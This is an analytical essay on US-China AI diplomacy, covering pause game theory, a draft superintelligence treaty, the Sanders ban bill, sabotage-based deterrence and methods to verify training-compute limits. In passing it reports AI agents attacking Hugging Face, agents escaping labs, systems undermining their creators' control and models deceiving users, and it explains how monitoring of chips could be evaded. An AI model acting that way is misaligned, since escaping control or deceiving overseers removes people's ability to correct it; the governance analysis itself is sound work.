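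China's response was also cool. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described the American debate as "fear-mongering" that would only hamper sound global governance of AI. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, quotes a Global Times passage describing an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". George Chen told Fortune that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power, and that China "does not need U.S. permission" to speed up or slow down. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called Amodei's essay "self-serving editorializing" by a company trying to keep a vanishing lead.

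A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Amodei was asking China to slow down and fall further behind at the same time. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he considers it necessary for pacing to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". He also wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, as well as penalties for distillation.

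But he also asked for a slowdown, which would bind his own company. If he only wanted to protect the lead, he could have asked for the chip controls alone. He seems to want the lead mostly to give American companies time to work on safety. This won't reassure Beijing much, since the controls hurt Chinese companies whatever their purpose.

Amodei's language doesn't help either. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter from a freelance policy adviser, Falcucci points out that Amodei calls China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" while expecting it to negotiate. Falcucci would start with what both countries stand to lose. Amodei could do that without changing his policy, but the chip controls, Beijing's main grievance, would remain in place.

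### The case for staying ahead

Bessent holds that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is a defence. If China took the lead, he said, "Nothing else would matter." Amodei agrees, and in a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) he describes two dangers of a Chinese lead. The first is that projects linked to the Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". The second is that, even without an accident, China could dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

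Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said, "You cannot do safety from second place." If the most capable model is Chinese, its developers' precautions matter most, and an American company can't set them. This is a fairly strong argument against stopping unilaterally. Even Bauschard, who teaches debate and criticises the race, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

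He finds the rest of the argument incomplete. Leading in AI might mean having the highest test scores, the best cyber defences or the most robots in factories, and different countries could lead in each. Drones also need minerals, factories, energy and trained crews, so a better model would not automatically produce a stronger army. An overwhelming American lead might also be dangerous, because Beijing could think it was running out of time and act against Taiwan before the advantage became permanent.

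His deepest objection is to the assumption that AI will stay under human control. Amodei warns that people could lose control of AI systems, but when he writes about China he expects the systems to be reliable weapons for whichever government builds them. If control is in doubt, winning the race might be worth much less than Bessent thinks. "Carefully preventing" is also hard to accept as a description of the American companies, since in 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic reported similar, less severe incidents.

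Many American officials would still fear that China would promise to slow down and then not do it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*, top officials doubt that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement, and Trump's advisers disagree about whether to negotiate. Skeptics can also point to the alleged distillation of American models by Chinese groups, which suggests that China is more eager to reach the frontier than its diplomats admit.

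### Whether Beijing fears losing control

In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. An anonymous American official told the Los Angeles Times that the article matched what members of Xi's government were saying privately, a claim others cannot check. But the article is more persuasive than most diplomatic statements, because an intelligence minister has little to gain by exaggerating threats to the party to please Americans.

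Xi made a gentler version of the point at the White House on 24 September, saying that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". This committed him to nothing, and no government argues for uncontrolled AI. The change in China's official statements over time is better evidence of its concern. Kyle Chan of Brookings notes that Xi named loss of control as a risk in a prominent speech in July, and that the subject has been appearing more often in official documents.

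Daniel Remler, now at CNAS, accepts that the Chinese Communist Party would dislike an AI that undermined its rule, but doubts that this matters for an agreement. He calls it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing sees an international problem with a negotiated solution, especially when it believes it is behind. The party could respond by supervising Chinese laboratories more closely, and China already has a process for controlling the release of advanced models.

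Domestic supervision would not protect China from an American accident, however. Agents that escaped from a laboratory in California could spread through Chinese networks, and no Chinese regulator could have inspected that laboratory. Beijing therefore has a selfish reason to care how American companies work. But this gives it a stronger reason to want the Americans to slow down than to slow down itself, which weakens the case for a joint slowdown.

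Chan also thinks that China has grown more willing to talk as it appears to fall behind. At that point, a government would start talking about safety whether it sincerely feared losing control of AI or wanted to hold back a stronger competitor. Beijing could show that its fear is sincere by delaying a Chinese model to its own disadvantage, but so far it has only made statements. Chen's article and Xi's speeches make it likely that Beijing takes the danger seriously enough to want warnings of accidents, but they are much weaker evidence that it would accept a limit on Chinese research.

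### When a pause is worth its cost

Axios described the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate even though both would gain from cooperating. The two governments may face the same problem. A country gains by pausing alone only if

$$H > D + O$$

where H is the expected harm that the pause avoids, D is the cost of delay, and O is the expected loss from being overtaken. If the rival keeps to the same pause, O disappears.

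Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose that losing control of a frontier model would do 1,000 units of harm to each country, whichever of them had built it. A one-year pause lowers the chance of such an accident in a country's own laboratories by two percentage points, so H is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. Going a year without better models does 15 units of harm. A rival that keeps going has a 30% chance of overtaking the country that pauses, which would do 100 units of harm, so O is 0.3 × 100 = 30.

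A country that pauses alone gains 20 and loses 45, which leaves it 25 worse off than if both had kept racing. If both pause, each benefits from the other's caution as well as its own, so each avoids 40 of harm, loses 15 from the delay and comes out 25 ahead. But a country that secretly keeps going while its rival pauses still gains 20 from the rival's caution, loses nothing from delay and gains 30 from the chance to overtake, for a total of 50.

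| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States pauses | US +25, China +25 | US −25, China +50 |
| The United States races | US +50, China −25 | US 0, China 0 |

Whatever the other country does, each is better off racing. Yet both would prefer a kept agreement to a race.

The result depends heavily on how dangerous each government thinks AI is. With the other numbers unchanged, even a joint pause is not worth the delay if it lowers the risk in each country by less than 0.75 percentage points. If it lowers the risk by more than 4.5 points, a country should pause whatever its rival does. An agreement is useful between those values. Someone who calls the danger a hoax is below that range and has no reason to negotiate. Amodei is within the range, since he thinks the extra time is very valuable but won't give up the American lead to get it.

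These numbers also determine how often inspectors would have to catch cheating. Suppose that when they catch a cheat early, the other country resumes work and both are back at zero. The expected value of cheating is then 50 multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. Honesty is worth 25, so inspectors need to catch more than half of all cheats. If leaders believe overtaking is worth ten times as much, 300 instead of 30, successful cheating would be worth 320, and inspectors would have to catch about 92%. Bessent and Trump make any agreement much harder to police when they describe AI as a contest in which only winning matters.

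Amodei's proposed conditions for an agreement follow the same reasoning. He would accept one only if verification was strong, or if the agreement was so narrow that cheating would not bring an overwhelming military advantage. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would meet the second condition. A country that broke it would do something terrible but would not get ahead in the rest of AI, so O would be small.

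The table doesn't account for the United States being ahead. Being overtaken is mostly an American worry, and an agreement that removed that danger would also remove China's chance to catch up. China would therefore gain less from a joint pause than the table suggests and would probably want something in return, most obviously chips, a concession Amodei has ruled out.

A preprint from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, includes this gap in its model of a two-country race. According to The New Indian Express, the model has four outcomes. Both countries may pause, both may race, or both may prefer to pause but not do so for fear that the other will cheat. In the fourth, which the researchers call "Subversion", the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. The newspaper says that Amodei's essay assumes this last outcome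 and proposes export controls to prevent it.

### What a year or two would cost the American lead

Estimates of the American lead are rough, and they measure different things. Kumari, citing Fortune, writes that American companies remain "months ahead" in performance. That comparison probably covers mostly models that outsiders can use, and it misses systems that companies keep to themselves, such as the internal model that led the July attack. Kumari also cites figures from Larridin, which measures AI use, showing some Chinese models handling about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks at around a fifth of the cost of American ones. American models kept their advantage on the most complex tasks. AI research probably includes many of those, so the lead may be larger in the work that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

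The US lead looks far bigger when measured by computing capacity. The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). This five-to-one advantage doesn't give the United States a fivefold lead in models, because Chinese companies have found ways to get more out of each chip. The performance gap is a better guide to where China would start if the United States paused, and the compute gap is a better guide to how fast China could then move.

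If the lead is less than twelve months, a one-year American pause would use it up. A gradual slowdown would have the same problem. In a hypothetical case, American companies are 12 months from a critical capability at full speed, and China is 8 months behind them. If the American companies worked at half speed, they would gain an extra year but reach the capability after 24 months, while China, at full speed, would reach it after 20 months.

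| American plan | United States arrives | China arrives at full speed | How much China would have to slow for the US to stay first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 12 months | 20 months | Not at all |
| One extra year | 24 months | 20 months | More than 17% |
| Two extra years | 36 months | 20 months | More than 44% |

China might slow down somewhat even without an agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American restraint would also hold back Chinese companies, because they would have less capable American models to use. If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on distillation, a slowdown of 17% seems plausible, but 44% seems much less so because they also have their own researchers and chips. On these assumptions, the United States might manage the shorter of Amodei's two periods alone, with some luck, but would probably need China's cooperation for the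 longer one.

Amodei expects tighter chip controls and better security to widen the American lead over the next three to five years, but he fears that a swarm capable of taking over the internet could appear in the next 6 to 12 months. An early slowdown would therefore have to use the months of lead that American companies already have.

The New Indian Express reports that in the KU Leuven preprint's model, the trailing country stops racing when it comes to believe a catastrophe would do more harm, and restricting its chips does not have the same effect. If that is right, evidence about accidents could do more to slow development than another round of export controls. The newspaper criticizes Amodei's essay for giving three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

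The two governments could share that evidence through the dialogue led by Bessent and He Lifeng. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance. Neither president would have to accept a slowdown first. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about countries restraining AI development together, but it warns against assuming that political will is fixed, since it might change dramatically once AI begins to transform the world.

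## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

A slowdown would still let companies build superintelligence eventually. Some scientists and politicians want governments to prohibit it, at least until researchers know how to control it. Some strategists don't expect rival countries to agree on anything so ambitious, and think each could hold the other back by threatening to sabotage its most dangerous projects.

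### Chinese and Western scientists who want red lines

The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, and the statement soon had almost 65,000 signatures. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and most scientists agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met.

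The signers include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also names Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who now directs an AI institute at Tsinghua.

Yao and Zhang had been working with Western colleagues on the subject for two years. In October 2023 they convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, near Oxford. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the participants warned that without coordinated global action, uncontrolled frontier development could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity".

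The second dialogue, held in Beijing in 2024, produced a list of red lines, or things no developer should build. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* lists among them systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. A year later the Shanghai statement, reproduced in *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, said that some existing systems were able and inclined to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. If so, developers had probably already crossed one of the Beijing red lines, without consequences.

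In 2026 the scientists turned to AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, which governments find easier to discuss. Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell all signed that year's London declaration, which asks states to work together against both threats. It warns that non-state actors with little technical skill will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The declaration's focus is close to what Bessent wants from the official dialogue. It also mentions loss of control, but as one of the broader challenges ahead.

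Yao belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that advises the government and represents China abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers the network's claim to have government support credible but calls the exact relationship unclear. According to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), another leading member, Yi Zeng, told the UN Security Council that people had given superintelligence no "practical reasons why they should protect humankind". That paper is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, which wants a ban and is therefore keen to find Chinese support for one.

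The signatures show that some people with access to the Chinese government favour a prohibition, but not that the government itself does. When Amodei proposed something much milder in September 2026, Beijing called the debate fear-mongering.

### A draft treaty led by Washington and Beijing

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose a treaty that would halt the advance of general AI until researchers can make superintelligence safe. The MIRI team thinks this may take decades. They would lift the ban only once certain conditions were met, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work.

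The draft starts with the United States and China because most frontier development happens there and neither country could achieve much alone. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, a developer elsewhere would catch up, probably in a couple of years.

The two governments would therefore be the first members of an Executive Council that runs the treaty. They would recruit other countries by promising security and access to AI infrastructure, and could impose sanctions on those that refused. A small council can change the rules quickly, which matters because AI is advancing fast. But such a council would be awkward for Beijing, which tells the UN that every country should have a say in governing AI.

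The treaty's main rule bans any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The Sanders bill sets a higher limit of 10²⁵ FLOP for its temporary pause. The times in this table assume the same 20,000 H100 chips as the hypothetical 87-day run.

| Size of run | Draft treaty | Sanders bill's pause | Time to reach it |
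|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Monitoring begins | Not covered | 21 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban begins | Not covered | 35 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Banned | Pause begins | 14 days |
| 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Banned | Paused | 87 days |

The proposed treaty's limit on training compute is low by today's standards. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and one of OpenAI's open-weight models about 5 × 10²⁴, so a company could not train either again under the treaty, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model.

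A limit on training would be hard to enforce if a country could hide its chips. The treaty's members would therefore locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under the table's assumptions, they would take 18 days to reach the level of training where monitoring begins and almost five years to reach the level that is banned. A small laboratory could therefore do a modest training run without being monitored, but it would have to link many such groups of chips to get near the frontier.

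The most controversial part of the treaty restricts research. Better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, in less than four years a training run just under the treaty's compute ceiling could produce a model as capable as one that takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP now. Its drafters fear that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they don't want governments monitoring those. So the treaty would ban research that makes general models more capable, along with research that would help people evade inspection. Work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars could continue.

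They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. An intelligence agency could manage that number, but one person could still come up with a new algorithm at home. Inspectors would allow only approved methods in large training runs, so using a new method there would at least leave evidence.

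### If a member cheats

Suppose a member state hides 20,000 H100s in an old mine and starts the 87-day run. Under a rule that covered only training, the other members would have 35 hours before the run broke the limit. Under the draft, the state would have broken the treaty long before, when it added a 17th chip to the cluster without telling anyone. The other members wouldn't have to prove what the chips were doing, and they might find the mine while workers were still installing power cables. For this reason, the draft treats chips already sold as a danger in their own right, even if newer ones soon outnumber them.

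If nobody finds the mine until day 30, the treaty is much weaker. Members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but the run would finish in eight weeks, and sanctions rarely change a determined government's mind that quickly. Countries could then escalate to other means of disrupting the project, which the paper compares with past interventions against weapons programmes.

They might do that to a small country, but it is harder to imagine if China or the United States is the one cheating, because the other would have to act against its partner on the council. The paper acknowledges that leaders might then weigh the danger of the secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. If they abandoned the treaty, the race it was written to prevent would begin, and both countries would be in more of a hurry.

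Destroying the chips would give other countries more time to respond if one broke the ban. A country without any AI chips or factories for making them might need a decade or more to rebuild, according to the proposal. The proposal keeps the chips because destroying them would deprive the world of the AI it already uses, and because strong inspections are expected to make up for the shorter warning.

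### What the treaty would cost

A halt lasting decades would give up a great deal, even if existing models stayed in use. Better general models might speed up the search for new drugs, and the delay would harm patients who needed those drugs. The authors accept these losses because they believe no government should tolerate even a 10% chance of human extinction.

The 10% figure is an opinion, though many well-informed people share it. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would turn out extremely badly, while most gave a lower figure. Even a 1% risk of extinction would be far higher than any government accepts from a nuclear power station, so a reader can reject the 10% figure and still find the argument troubling. But someone who thinks the risk is one in a million, or that safety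 research needs more capable models to study, has good reason to prefer the drugs.

Scher and colleagues argue against the less disruptive plan of waiting to pause development until dangerous capabilities are close, because nobody can reliably predict when a training run will produce them. They add that once a company has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train the next one, which requires much more intrusive inspection.

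That second point is now a problem for their own draft. They wrote in November 2025 that the treaty would be sufficient "if implemented today". The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 used models that OpenAI had already trained, and Amodei says AI is now helping to build its successors. A ban on new training would leave those models running. An updated treaty would probably also need rules for the strongest existing models, such as limits on how many copies a company may use for AI research.

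The draft would also give governments new powers to watch researchers and concentrate chips in a few places, both of which would be useful to a dictator. Its authors answer that superintelligence could give between one and ten people unrivalled power with hardly any public oversight, which would be far worse. This argument is persuasive if someone is likely to build a superintelligence that obeys its owners, but less so if superintelligence is a long way off, because the surveillance would start at once.

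Washington would object to losing its lead, a drawback the treaty proposal acknowledges. The proposal also acknowledges that neither government is worried enough yet to sign, so it suggests building up to the treaty in stages, beginning with confidence-building and transparency. The incident channel could count as a first step, although neither president has described it as one.

### What the Sanders bill would forbid

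On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met in Washington, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which would not need China's agreement, would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence shortly before introducing the bill. An early summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording arguably covered some existing chatbots. Under the definition in the September press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce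 Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system must either exceed human performance across most domains or be capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. The second test could in principle apply to a narrow system, such as one that can design viruses but do little else.

An official could apply neither test in time. Researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a model exceeds people in most domains, and they would need a finished model to try. Nobody could safely test whether a system was able to disempower humanity by giving it the chance. The bill therefore depends on the controls that come earlier:

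- The pause would begin at once for systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, as Stan reports in The Next Web (Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).
- After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public.
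- The bill would ban models with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The last of these controls would determine much of what the bill bans, and it is the hardest to interpret. Current models sometimes deceive users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it, so an official who applied the control strictly could ban products that millions of people use. A more lenient reading would require deciding how much deception to allow. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs from the technology.

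The pause ends when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Congress could prolong it for years by refusing to pay for the staff, and a president who disliked the law could try to end it early by approving weak rules. The day before the bill came out, Trump told the UN that "We will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. He may have meant AI in general, but he would be unlikely to supervise the ban strictly.

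A person who broke or evaded the bill's rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving it. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The Lieu–Moran proposal would instead make companies preserve a dangerous model's weights for investigators. Destroying the weights is safer if someone might steal them or restart the model, but it removes the best evidence of what went wrong.

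### The bill's answer to China

The bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls. Sanders also urged Trump to discuss a ban with Xi. But American companies would have to stop immediately, even without an agreement with China.

Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry and elsewhere had objected to a domestic pause without an international agreement, but replied that no other industry gets to set its own limits according to how much risk it will accept. This is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address the concern about China. If MIRI's estimate of six months is right, a long American pause would let a company outside the law's reach take the lead. Supporters could still favor a pause if they think the next American model is more dangerous than the next Chinese one, or that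 an American ban would make a worldwide one easier to negotiate.

If China ran the secret project in the mine, the bill would offer only diplomacy and tighter export controls, which wouldn't remove the chips already there. If an American agency ran it, the Justice Department would have to prosecute its own government. According to the sponsors' summaries, the bill would ban "any person or entity" from building superintelligence, but the summaries don't mention the armed forces or intelligence agencies, the parts of government most likely to try in secret. An explicit clause covering them would be a simple improvement, and Beijing would surely ask for one before it trusted the ban.

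The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on weaker rules. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Some of the people who would lose their jobs under the proposal support it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted something "more measured".

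### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely on fear instead of law. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang has since taken charge of Meta's frontier models. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War theory that neither superpower would launch its missiles because the other would retaliate. It should work like this:

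1. A country considers building an AI that would let it dominate everyone else.
2. It knows that its rivals are watching and couldn't afford to let it finish.
3. It expects them to sabotage the project first, perhaps with a covert cyberattack and in the extreme case by bombing the data centre.
4. It decides that the project isn't worth starting.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the leading AI powers already deter each other from seeking dominance through AI, because each could easily sabotage the other's projects. Its plan combines this deterrence with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors and to strengthen each country's own economy and military. The plan doesn't prohibit superintelligence as such. Two countries could go on improving their models, provided neither tried to leave the other helpless.

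To deter a superintelligence project, a rival state would have to know where the project is, how far it has got and whether it aims at dominance. The builder would have to know that the rival can find this out and would act on it. Nuclear deterrence is easier in this respect because a missile launch is unmistakable and retaliation can wait until afterwards. Retaliation would be useless against a superintelligence that had already won, so a president would have to attack a training run before anyone knew what it would produce.

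The hidden mine is therefore the worst case for this plan, because a government that believes nobody knows about its project has no reason to expect sabotage. In the hypothetical joint pause, inspectors had to catch more than half of all cheats, and far more if leaders badly wanted to overtake. A saboteur has to both find a project and stop it, so one that found 80% of secret projects and stopped 80% of those would stop only 64% overall. That might deter a cautious government, but not one that agrees with Bessent that nothing matters except who is ahead.

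Stopping a training run permanently is also harder than interrupting it, because a copy of the weights saved in another city would survive a missile strike. The builder would lose its chips, which might take a year to replace, but could then resume from the last copy. Covertly corrupting the training for weeks might do more damage, but only if the builder's engineers failed to notice.

Sabotage could also lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a range of methods, so a government could begin with something small and deniable. But a strike on a data centre near Beijing or in Virginia would be an attack on a nuclear power's home territory, and its leaders might retaliate with more than a similar strike. Even small attacks are risky if both countries expect them. If runaway American AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory by accident, Beijing would have good reason to think it was the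 threatened sabotage, and would find it hard to believe a message through the incident channel saying otherwise.

The draft treaty may also end in sabotage, but its members would first have agreed on a ceiling and admitted inspectors. They could better tell when someone had exceeded the ceiling, and a country keeping to the rules could prove it before anyone attacked. Deterrence without an agreement leaves each government to guess what the other is building and how much it will tolerate. Two governments that wanted to avoid a mistaken strike would have good reason to tell each other where their largest data centres are and what they use them for.

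## How a limit on AI training could be verified

A government may lie about what its data centres are doing, so its rival will want to check. Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody in either country will train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That limit is a hundred times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty and matches the compute figure in California's vetoed bill. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which set a ceiling on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

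An H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run that reaches the limit takes

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{11}\ \text{chip-seconds}$$

A developer could do that work quickly with many chips or slowly with fewer. The power figures below are based on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW).

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Power |
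|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 100 MW |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 10 MW |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 1 MW |

About 80,000 American homes together use 100 MW. Newer chips do more work per watt, so anyone using them to break the limit would need less power.

### Satellite images and electricity records

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which it has to remove. A 10 MW data centre may cover only 2,000 square metres, but it normally uses cooling towers or large water-cooled plants. Cooling equipment that large looks unusual from above on such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones.

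Smaller sites look ordinary because a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four sites below that size. They warn that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

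Satellites would therefore probably spot the 100,000-chip site and might spot the one with 10,000. A careful violator could put the 10,000 chips underground or divide them among ten networked sites of 1 MW each. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to split training this way with little loss of efficiency.

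Electricity records can also help locate data centres, because a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, while an office uses much less after dark. Cryptocurrency mines and cold stores also draw constant power, so this pattern doesn't prove that a site is a data centre. Researchers estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to check, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Electricity companies supply the records, and a government that wanted to cheat could order them to falsify the figures.

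Neither method shows what the chips are calculating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images only as a supplement to stronger checks.

### Counting chips from the factory onwards

New chips are relatively easy to count because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors at these companies' factories could record every AI chip and follow it to a declared data centre. Location checks could then show whether it stayed there. If counting failed, governments could halt production.

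The larger problem is chips already sold. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days. It would be hard to hide them all in one place, but a developer evading the limit would need only 1% of them to reach the same total in 290 days.

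Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch had located the buildings that house just 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

A US–China agreement would also have to cover chip factories in both countries' supply chains. American inspectors would need access to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and Chinese inspectors would want access to TSMC. TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, whose government Beijing does not recognise, so agreeing on access there could take longer than settling any technical question about serial numbers.

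### Random checks of declared chips

Once a country has declared its chips, inspectors don't need to examine them all. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the design that most later work builds on. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) It works like this:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware copies the part of the model's weights that is in its memory.
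2. The chip computes a hash of the copy, which is a short fingerprint that practically no other data would match. The owner keeps the copy, and the chip keeps the hash.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, look for tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the owner has to produce the matching weights and a record of the training that led to them.

The weights have to be copied at random moments because the owner could otherwise load weights from a permitted model just before each copy. Inspectors have to handle the chips to check for firmware tampering, which would probably leave physical damage. An owner who doesn't want foreign inspectors in the building could send the selected chips to a neutral site.

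If a share f of the declared chips has broken the rule and inspectors check n chips, the chance of catching at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

Suppose China declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run. Then f is 1%, and 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one of those chips, as in the search for hidden flaws in chips. If China uses only 1,000, f is 0.1% and the chance falls to 26%. Inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to restore the 95% chance.

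Using fewer chips helps a cheater less than these figures suggest, because the training run takes longer, giving inspectors more time to find it. With 300 checks a month, inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding the 1,000-chip project within ten months, by which time it would have done about a tenth of the work. Shavit similarly finds that stretching out a run raises the chance of avoiding detection by less than 5%.

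This works only if developers have to declare large runs in advance. Otherwise a developer whose run has used 10²⁵ FLOP hasn't broken any rule yet and can claim it was about to stop. Shavit's guarantee covers runs that reach twice the limit, because the weights from the first half are not evidence of a breach. To catch a run before it passed 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would have to start asking questions well below that level.

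Verification would need relatively few inspectors. Shavit calculates that if the world had 10 million chips, about 6,000 chip checks a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP within 30 days of its end. He expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so six inspectors could do it. Catching runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

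All this applies only to chips that the country has declared. If the 10,000 chips are in a mine and undeclared, f is zero and so is the chance of catching them, however many checks the inspectors make. Shavit would also have to exempt some declared chips from keeping records, because the same hardware runs climate models and other scientific work, and he knew of no simple way for the firmware to tell that work apart from AI training.

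### Re-running part of a training job

A hash proves that certain weights were on a chip, but not how much compute produced them. To make the compute verifiable, Shavit wants developers to keep a transcript of each run, including the training data, the settings and copies of the weights saved during training. Inspectors could load one saved copy, repeat the next stretch of training and check whether the result matches the next saved copy.

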